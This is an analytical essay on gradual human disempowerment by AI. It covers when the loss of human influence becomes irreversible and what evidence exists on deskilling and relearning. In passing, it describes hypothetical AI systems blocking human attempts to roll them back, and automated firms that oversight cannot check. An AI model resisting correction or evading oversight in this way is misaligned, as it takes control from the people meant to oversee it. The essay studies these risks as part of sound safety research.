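# The point of no return in gradual human disempowerment by AI

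## What gradual disempowerment is and why its reversal is in doubt

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence takes over the work that made people necessary. It differs from the better-known scenario of an AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems seize control quickly and against resistance. In gradual disempowerment, firms, ministries, armies and households hand over tasks one at a time, mostly for ordinary reasons such as lower cost or better results, and human influence shrinks as a side effect. Each step is usually called delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system, whether or not a person still signs it off. A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends has delegated the decision, even though the officer still signs the form.

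Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known statement of the idea in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They posted a long version in January 2025 and published a shorter one that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report experiments. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026. Much of the alarm comes from the claim that the loss of human power could become permanent. Societies often make bad arrangements and later abandon them, but it is much less clear whether they could abandon this one, and until when.

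### Forerunners

The worry predates today's AI systems. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described slow catastrophes he called "whimpers". In one, evolutionary competition erodes human values and, once under way, may "prove difficult or impossible to halt". Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a future in which machine learning systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or reported safety, slowly displace human reasoning as the force that steers society. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, described an economy in which automated companies come to trade mostly with one another and no longer need people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible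 collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues assume less than some of these predecessors. Christiano described what happens if developers fail to build AI systems that try to do what their users want, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if developers succeed. Their scenario also doesn't need Kasirzadeh's triggering event. The institutions might keep running smoothly while benefiting people less and less.

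### The argument

Why do governments and markets serve ordinary people at all, as far as they do? Part of the answer is that people vote, and choose what to buy. The other part is that no government or market has ever been able to run without human labour and thought. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, the web version of their paper, build on this in six claims:

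1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are fairly well aligned with people at present, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. Two things maintain the alignment: deliberate acts such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labour and cognition.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
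4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the rest. Economic power can buy influence over regulation, for example, and the regulation can then bring in more economic power.
6. If many systems drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

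The argument depends mostly on institutions' reliance on people. People have leverage over institutions that need their work, taxes or obedience. A railway company has to reach an agreement with striking drivers because the trains don't run without them. If software drives the trains, the drivers may still have a union, a legal right to strike and public sympathy, but a strike no longer stops the trains.

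People would still vote and buy things after such a change, but their votes and purchases could lose influence. Customers influence companies by spending money, and most people get their money from work. If wages dwindle and companies earn more of their revenue from other automated companies, human customers' preferences have less effect on what the economy produces. Similarly for votes, Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

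People tend to overlook their leverage because, as *Gradual Disempowerment* points out, nobody has ever seen a society without it. This is also the hardest part of the argument to test. Because no economy or state has ever functioned without its people, nobody can measure how much of the present good treatment of citizens comes from need and how much from law, habit or moral conviction. If need accounts for only a small part, people might keep much of their influence after losing their jobs. The paper's historical evidence is indirect. Past regimes confiscated property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but all of them relied on people, which gave those people some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Full automation would remove both protections.

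The change could start before machines do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on disempowerment in the everyday use of chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams work faster or better than unaided humans, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, competition would already favour work that has drifted from what people want, even while people help produce it. Employment statistics could miss this stage altogether.

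### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even grow richer, but have less and less say over where the economy is going. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs.

Critch and Russell's story "The Production Web" describes both relative and absolute disempowerment. It begins with software that is meant to help managers run their companies but can do nearly all of their work. Within a few years machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Companies that keep human workers cannot match their competitors' prices, and almost all of them either automate fully or close. Life gets better for most people, because goods are cheap and many of those who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire on. Meanwhile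 a group of automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begins to supply its own needs, with no input from outside the group. Auditors learn little from the firms' records, and even the boards of directors cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Up to this point the disempowerment is relative. It becomes absolute when the firms' production depletes farmland, drinking water and finally the oxygen in the air.

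The story is fiction, offered as one way things could go, but it illustrates a problem of timing. During relative disempowerment, people still have the wealth to change course but little reason to, because their living standards are rising. Average income, the most familiar measure of how a society is doing, would be rising too. By the time everyone has a reason to change course, they may no longer have the means to do so.

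### How far AI use had spread by late 2026

AI use was growing quickly in 2026, with little reported effect on jobs. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms using AI in any business function rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). In the bureau's October release, use was 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). But when the bureau asked, between November 2025 and February 2026, how AI had affected a firm's total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of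 firms used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much firms delegate to AI, because a firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot and a firm that lets software choose its suppliers both count as users. The answers about jobs date from early 2026 or before, when fewer firms used AI, but they suggest that most firms at that time still needed about as many people as they had before.

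### Why the loss might be irreversible

In the abstract of *Position*, Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over crucial societal systems. The worry is that people would have no realistic way to reverse the loss, even though it would still be physically possible for a country to switch off its automated ministries and hire clerks again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and all realistic means of restoring it, which could happen while they still hold formal authority. Where to draw this line is disputed.

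The main reason to expect gradual disempowerment to be irreversible is that it weakens the means people would need to reverse it. Voters who want a law protecting human jobs, for example, need a government that responds to them and enough public agreement to get the law passed. Companies that gain from automation have an incentive to spend some of their gains on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and if this works, they have more to spend the next time. AI may also give governments far greater influence over what citizens read and believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. A society that waits ten years to act may therefore have a larger problem and less ability to solve it.

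Two terms from economics and political science help describe how this could happen. A ratchet effect is a process in which each step is easier to take than to undo. A company can dismiss its accountants in a month, but to reverse the decision it has to find and train new ones and then bear costs that its rivals don't have. Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it is harder than staying, even if another state would be better. A ratchet can lead to lock-in, but so can a single large decision. Critch and Russell's story "The Production Web" ends in a severe case of lock-in. The best outcome available to its characters is an orchestrated shutdown of the automated companies, followed by decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, and possibly famine. A population facing those consequences might reasonably put off the shutdown year after year.

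Cost may not be the only obstacle to reversal. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano considered a world that has built a collective system much more powerful than humans. He thought rolling it back would be hard because people would have no other options and because the system could stop them. Keeping trained human staff in reserve would give people an alternative, but it would be of little use against a system able to block the change. By then, Christiano thought, almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the machines, would oppose the change.

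All of this reasoning is qualitative. It makes a good case that going back gets harder as delegation proceeds, but the difficulty might level off well before going back becomes impossible. Resistance might also grow along with the losses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict and opposition that would push the other way. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate in time, and their answer, "not necessarily", leaves open the possibility that people would.

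None of these writers says where the point of no return lies. Kulveit and colleagues name the thresholds as a question for research. Kasirzadeh, whose account also depends on critical thresholds, leaves their value to other work. Critch and Russell include an inflection point in their story, but the characters find it hard to perceive. Christiano suggests that there may be no discrete point at which people broadly agree that things have gone wrong.

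## What counts as a point of no return

Writers on AI risk mean different things when they say it could become too late. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe a threshold past which people may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing to reclaim decisions. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which normal institutional processes cannot undo the erosion of human capacity. A society could pass one of these thresholds years before the others, because the definitions differ on what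 people lose, which people lose it, and why they cannot get it back.

### What people lose, and which people

Kokotajlo focuses on the ability to prevent a future harm, which people can lose while they still run everything. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make a lot of money. AI capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and the profits create so much political opposition to limits on AI that nobody can slow development or keep AI systems out of powerful positions. Officials, judges and managers might still know how to do their jobs at this stage, so Moon and Boudreaux's threshold could be some way off. But if nothing can stop AI systems from replacing them, Kokotajlo's point of no return has already passed.

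Sahoo looks at institutions' ability to contest and modify what AI systems recommend. That ability can decline a long way while people still vote and pass budgets.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on loss of control never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that people can have it at one level and lack it at another. A government whose officials can no longer calculate a company's tax bill by hand has lost control of a low-level task, but it keeps control of what the task was for if it can still set the tax rates, check the results and change its software supplier. Most people in rich countries could not grow their own food, and few of them would call that disempowerment. The permanent loss of a skill matters for human influence mainly when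 people needed the skill to control something more important.

Chin and colleagues also stress that control is relative to a person or group. Kokotajlo's "we" is a small community of people worried about AI, who could lose their influence while a government or a mass movement still had plenty. Conversely, if a handful of officials could switch off the automated ministries whenever they liked, the change would be reversible for them but not for citizens who had no way to make them do it.

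### Low influence and permanent loss

The amount of influence people have at a given time does not settle whether they could regain what they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses two separate quantities for this. H_agency is the influence people have at a particular time, on a scale from 0 (none that is meaningful) to 1 (strong influence). Q_agency is a probability:

Q_agency = P(people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given F)

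Here F is some specified process involving AI, such as a decade of heavy delegation.

People can have a lot of influence now but little chance of having it later, or the reverse. A patient under general anaesthetic has no influence over the operation but will almost certainly be making decisions again by the evening. A family that has signed a binding contract to sell its company next month still has all its votes today but will soon lose them for good. The early years of gradual disempowerment might be more like the sale, since people would still have most of their influence while their chance of keeping it fell.

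The paper offers no calibrated way to measure either quantity. A low value of either does not show that a permanent loss has occurred, and neither does a failure to recover by some date. A country that has not restored human control of its courts after thirty years might still do so later. Anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why the realistic ways of reversing it will remain unavailable.

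### What kind of "cannot"

A reversal might be physically impossible, it might require more sacrifice than society could bear, or those with the power to carry it out might not want it.

Official definitions have become somewhat clearer about this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The older wording depends partly on what people know, since a path might exist that nobody has found. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording but explicitly includes cases in which people cede control passively, so it covers gradual disempowerment. *AI Loss of Control Incident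 Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording and classifies incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". That seems sensible for emergency planning, because a government can prepare for an extremely costly recovery.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, makes a similar distinction. In "bounded" loss of control, people can contain the damage, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, but the category covers only human extinction. A future in which people live comfortably but never regain their influence does not clearly fit the scheme.

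In gradual disempowerment the obstacle would often be economic or political. Sahoo accepts that an institution past the threshold could in theory rebuild its expertise, but argues that a rational institution won't, because AI systems that do the work better would compete for the same money. This is a prediction about what institutions will choose, so it doesn't establish Sahoo's stronger claim that recovery becomes infeasible "even if political will exists". Governments with enough political will, for instance in wartime, spend money in ways that an ordinary comparison of returns would not justify. Emergency laws and revolutions also fall outside normal institutional processes, so a country could pass Sahoo's threshold and still recover.

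In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux considers more kinds of obstacle and gives three reasons why a loss of human agency could become irreversible. AI systems in control would have to decide to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI systems from all the decision-making structures that had come to include them would be very costly and complex.

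### A working test

Turned round, Boudreaux's reasons give a test of whether people could take a function back. A reversal needs:

1. **Skills:** enough people who are able to do the work.
2. **Authority:** someone with both the right and the practical power to order the change.
3. **Acceptable cost:** a price, in money, time and worse performance, that this person is willing to pay.

The point of no return has passed when at least one of these is missing and people cannot rebuild it.

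The words about rebuilding are necessary because people can often use one condition to repair another. If the skills are gone, a minister with authority and a budget can pay for training. If the minister thinks the cost is too high, voters can elect someone else, or engineers can find a cheaper way. If a government has signed away its authority, it may be able to regain it through negotiation or legislation. Losing a condition is therefore a reason to worry, but the loss is final only when the means of repair are missing too.

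The cost condition is meant for cases in which many people want the function back, but those who could order the change refuse because of the cost, and nobody can persuade or replace them. For everyone else, the refusal has the same effect as if reversal were impossible, even though those refusing could still do it. The condition isn't meant for cases in which everyone understands the arrangement, prefers it and remains free to change their minds, because such an arrangement has disempowered nobody.

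### A tax office that delegates over ten years

Suppose a national tax office starts using an AI system to assess company tax returns. At first 4,000 trained assessors check its work. The system makes fewer mistakes than they do, and refunds arrive sooner.

In year 3 the office stops hiring trainees. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this to happen even before machines can do a whole job, since employers and workers have less reason to invest in a skill that may soon lose its value. In year 6 a new finance minister asks what going back would involve. The office would need thousands of new staff, and refunds would be slower and revenue lower for about five years. The minister decides against it, so the cost condition fails. But 900 experienced assessors still work in the office and could train others, and a scandal or an election could change the decision.

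By year 8, the last assessors who had handled a complicated return without the system have left, so the skills condition fails as well. The government could still bring people out of retirement or borrow staff from abroad, but rebuilding would now take ten years, longer than most governments last. In year 10, the country joins a system shared with its neighbours, under a treaty that lets a member leave only if the others agree. Nobody in the country can now order that the work go back to human assessors, so the authority condition fails.

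In year 13, newspapers discover that the system has begun to let some large automated companies pay far too little, the first harm the public notices. The current minister wants to put people back in charge but has no trained staff and no right to leave the treaty, and the neighbouring countries are content with the system.

If the same fault had come to light in year 6, the minister might well have accepted the cost, and human assessors could have been back at work by year 11. By year 13 it was too late to go back, but no single date in between marks the change. In year 8 a determined government could perhaps have kept a ten-year training programme going through two or three elections. In year 10 it would also have needed its neighbours' consent. The chance of going back fell steeply over about four years, while the office seemed to be doing better than ever.

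In a later essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo writes that the point of no return will probably be an extended period in which influence gradually declines, rather than a literal day. He also thinks it could come years before AI has any large effect on economic growth. Apollo Research describes a related "state of vulnerability", in which nothing has yet gone wrong but AI systems have enough capabilities, resources and permissions for a single malfunction to set off a serious loss of control.

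The date also depends on what people outside the tax office do. If the neighbouring countries had kept their own assessors, they could have lent some as trainers in year 8. If companies use AI to write tax returns too long and complicated for any person to check, 4,000 assessors may no longer be enough, even if none has left. An office could therefore pass its point of no return without changing anything it does. Sahoo similarly argues that the threshold depends on how fast AI capabilities grow, how deeply institutions have delegated and at which levels they have lost capacity.

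Expectations could also change when the point of no return arrives. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers wrongly expect a bank to fail and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. If everyone comes to believe that no human will ever assess company taxes again, ministers will stop funding the training and students will stop applying for it, and the belief will come true. Fear that a threshold is close could also delay it, if it led people to organise while they still had the means.

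Other functions would probably lose the three conditions in a different order. A hospital that delegates diagnosis to AI might keep its authority for a long time, and many patients might be willing to pay for human doctors, but it would lose skills that take a decade or more to teach. An office that issues parking permits might never reach a point of no return, because it could train new clerks in weeks. In an automated army, authority looks like the weakest condition, because anyone trying to reverse the automation would have to give orders to the force that might resist.

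For a society, the most important functions are the ones people use to repair the others, such as legislating, holding elections, teaching and enforcing court orders. If these still worked, a country could delegate many ordinary tasks that would be hard to take back and still recover most of them. If people lost these functions too, losses that had been repairable could become permanent, even if nothing else changed.

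### Whether recovery is always possible at some price

One could object that no point of no return exists. As long as people are alive, they can relearn skills, win back authority and find the money, so recovery is always possible, however difficult. Kokotajlo's own historical parallel partly supports this. He suggests that by 1700 it was fairly clear that European powers would dominate the world and that other peoples could do little about it. Yet most of the territories that Europeans colonised became independent during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Jedlička also thinks the course of AI's spread through society may branch or reverse.

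The objection is probably right that the chance of recovery never falls to exactly zero. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) addresses the same difficulty in defining an existential catastrophe. It gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. A definition that requires permanence would seem to exclude this regime, even though people have the same reasons to avoid it as a permanent one. The paper therefore defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability.

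Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0. If the chance of a free future is 90% before the regime takes power, 5% afterwards and 0.1% once it has perfected its surveillance, the expected value falls from 90 to 5 and then to 0.1. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count both falls as catastrophes, although the chance of a free future never reaches zero.

The point of no return can be defined by how likely recovery is within a stated time, such as twenty years. A time limit is needed because a very slow recovery helps hardly anyone who suffered the loss. In the mathematical model of *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a society that delegates to AI for a decade can regain its abilities, but only after centuries of sustained practice without AI, so its probability of recovering within twenty years is close to zero.

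It also helps to split the probability into two parts:

P(recovery within 20 years) = P(someone with the power to do so orders it in time) × P(it succeeds in time, once ordered)

The first part covers authority and acceptable cost, and the second mostly covers skills. To use invented figures, the tax office in year 6 might have a 30% chance of getting the order and a 90% chance of carrying it out, or 27% overall. In year 10 the figures might be 5% and 40%, or 2% overall. In year 6 the main problem is that nobody wants to give the order, so it would make sense to look for cheaper ways of going back. By year 10 more training would do little good unless the country could also get out of the treaty.

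If the probability of recovery drops steeply over a few years, it is reasonable to call those years the point of no return. If it declines evenly over half a century, the objection is partly right, and any threshold, such as a 10% chance of recovery within twenty years, is a convention. People could still agree on a threshold and act on it, as regulators do when they set a limit for a pollutant whose harm rises smoothly with the dose.

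At first, most such probabilities would be little better than guesses, but people could check some of them. If a tax office says it could return to human assessors within two years, someone can ask it to try with part of its work. No similar test could show that a loss is permanent, because recovery might always come later.

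## How fast human skills fade and how fast they return

If a government orders its staff to take a function back from AI, its success depends largely on how many people can still do the work. Researchers have recently run many experiments on how people perform when they lose access to an AI tool. They have paid far less attention to how quickly those people recover, although recovery matters more for whether a loss is permanent.

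### Doctors who search for polyps with AI

Deskilling is the decline of an ability that people no longer practise because a tool does the work. Much of the evidence for it among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

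*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is striking because the 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

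A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that this time could greatly affect what the doctors found.

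The results of the examinations with AI are another reason to doubt that the whole 6-point fall was a loss of skill. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the centres had found without it a few months earlier. In twenty earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have become less careful even with the software on, but it's also possible that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would explain part of the fall.

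Two longer studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers withdrew it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. That apparent lasting gain disappears after adjusting for who did the examinations, because the three doctors with the lowest detection rates did very few in the last phase. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a single-centre study of 4,712 patients in Japan, detection without AI held steady over three years in which half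 the examination rooms had the software. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over so long a period for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may fade after the software is removed. This fits Budzyń and colleagues' explanation that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. A doctor who has stopped paying attention can presumably start again much sooner than one who has forgotten what to look for.

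But the Norwegian study did not measure recovery. Nobody tested its doctors without AI during the second phase, so they may never have lost any skill. A small lasting loss is also possible, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Evidence from other branches of medicine is scarcer still. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues.

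### Practice that never happened

Randomized experiments give better evidence about cause. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one in high-school mathematics. It covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school, with four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a GPT-4 tool that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a tutor version that gave hints, and some without AI.

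An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the ordinary chatbot improved performance during practice by 48% and the tutor by 127%. When the students then worked alone, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The tutor's safeguards prevented most of this loss.

These students were learning new material, so the 17% measures what they failed to learn, not what they forgot. A refresher may be enough to recover a forgotten skill, but someone who never learned it has to start from the beginning.

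Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that using AI hurt people's unaided performance within a quarter of an hour. In their first experiment, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

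Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whose results to count. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass by asking the AI. A second experiment with 667 people used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The loss also seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

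People do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes, but the AI group had missed some practice and perhaps lost some patience. A short period of unaided work might have made up for both. Liu and colleagues could not tell, because they tested people only immediately after removing the AI.

The design of an AI assistant can reduce how much skill its users lose. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback to help them judge when to rely on an AI assistant later performed about as well without the assistant as people who had never had one. According to the paper, restricting the answers an assistant gives can prevent a loss of skill, but earlier work had not shown users doing better on their own than people without AI.

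It is hard to tell from people's work with AI how well they would do without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker participants may have been more likely to ask for help, so the AI may not have caused this gap. But predictions of the AI users' unassisted speed, based on their performance with AI, were also too high, by 0.22 items a minute on average. An employer who sees only assisted work could overestimate how well the staff would cope alone.

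### What pilots kept and what they lost

Pilots have worked with automation for decades, so their experience gives some idea of how long-term delegation affects people who were once fully trained. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off.

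The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. With the autopilot and its guidance display switched off, they followed the planned route with few serious errors. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach.

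The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the alerts that normally identify the fault. When the airspeed readings became wrong, all 16 pilots said that something was amiss, but 15 followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who reported some recent practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others.

The study's main weakness is that the pilots had not taken the same test earlier in their careers. All 16 had trained thoroughly in the older method of navigation, so forgetting is the likely explanation, but some may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe did have a baseline. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls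 well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Casner and colleagues found one sign that supervising automation can preserve these mental skills. They asked pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With 16 pilots, this is only suggestive, but it raises a doubt about plans that keep a person "in the loop" to watch an AI system, since the supervisor may be losing the ability to work out what has gone wrong.

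### Relearning

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus described this in 1885, and psychologists call the reduction in learning time "savings". If someone needed ten hours to learn a procedure and needs four to relearn it years later, the savings are 60%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, expect normal savings when people relearn skills they lost by delegating to AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, likewise describes the loss of an acquired skill as easier, in principle, to reverse than the other harms it discusses, because the trainee can practise again.

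None of the AI experiments described here directly tested how fast skills return. To measure recovery, researchers would have to test people without AI before they start using it, again after months of use, and then repeatedly after they stop. Pedersen and colleagues came closest but left out the unaided test in the middle. *The enrichment paradox* presents a mathematical model which implies that recovery from near-total dependence would take centuries. It cites the Turkish students with the hint-giving tutor as having "recovered fully", but those students had mostly avoided the loss.

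Even fast relearning may be too slow in an emergency. Margondai and colleagues point out that a pilot or surgeon who needs a skill at once cannot stop to practise it, so any delay means failing at the task. This is a serious problem if an AI system breaks down suddenly. Delay matters less in a planned return to human work, because a hospital could leave the software on while its doctors retrain, and waiting several months would do little harm. But delay is dangerous if people want to take the work back because they no longer trust the system, since they would have to rely on it while they retrain.

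Armed forces have long had to work out how much practice people need to keep a skill. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their entire careers. Practice helps an organisation only while it still employs people who have skills to maintain.

### How the United States relearned to make Fogbank

An organisation can lose a capability even if no individual forgets anything. Its experts retire, it throws away their notes or never records what they know, and it sells or dismantles the equipment. The US nuclear weapons programme lost the ability to make a material called Fogbank in this way, and *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes what it took to recover it.

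In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The refurbishment needed Fogbank, a material the weapons complex had last made in the 1980s. There were few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

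The agency recognised the danger at once and took three precautions. It would build a new plant by March 2005, leaving about two years for trial production. It would use the pilot plant to relearn the process during construction. And it would look into a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make.

Construction ran about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules, and the delay halved the time for trial production. The agency stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other weapons programmes and resumed it in 2004. It had dropped the substitute early on, partly because it was confident it could make a material it had made before, although a review of its previous warhead programme had warned that this assumption is often wrong.

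In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue" but didn't solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. Relearning Fogbank cost $69 million more than the agency had planned: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

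The recovery eventually worked. The agency later said, in answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, that it had resolved all the production problems and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The Center also disputes the common view that the case shows lost expertise, arguing that GAO's findings point to bad management. This argument has some merit, since GAO notes that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. But better managers would still have had to build a plant and spend two years learning to make something their predecessors had made routinely.

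The agency had lost the knowledge and the plant, but it still had the authority to restart production, funding from Congress, and a customer that no competitor could take in the meantime. It needed only one material, and it had a pilot plant and several national laboratories to help. About eight years still passed between the first warnings and the first refurbished warhead. A ministry trying to rebuild a profession of several thousand people, against the wishes of those paying for it, would probably take longer. Fogbank may also make recovery look easier than it usually is, because organisations that give up on a lost capability have less reason to document what happened.

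### When nobody is left to teach

The savings in relearning help only people who once had the skill. If a profession stops training newcomers, each retirement removes someone who could have relearned the skill quickly and taught others. Once the last of them has retired, people have to rebuild the skill from documents, as the agency did with Fogbank, or from whatever the machines can teach them.

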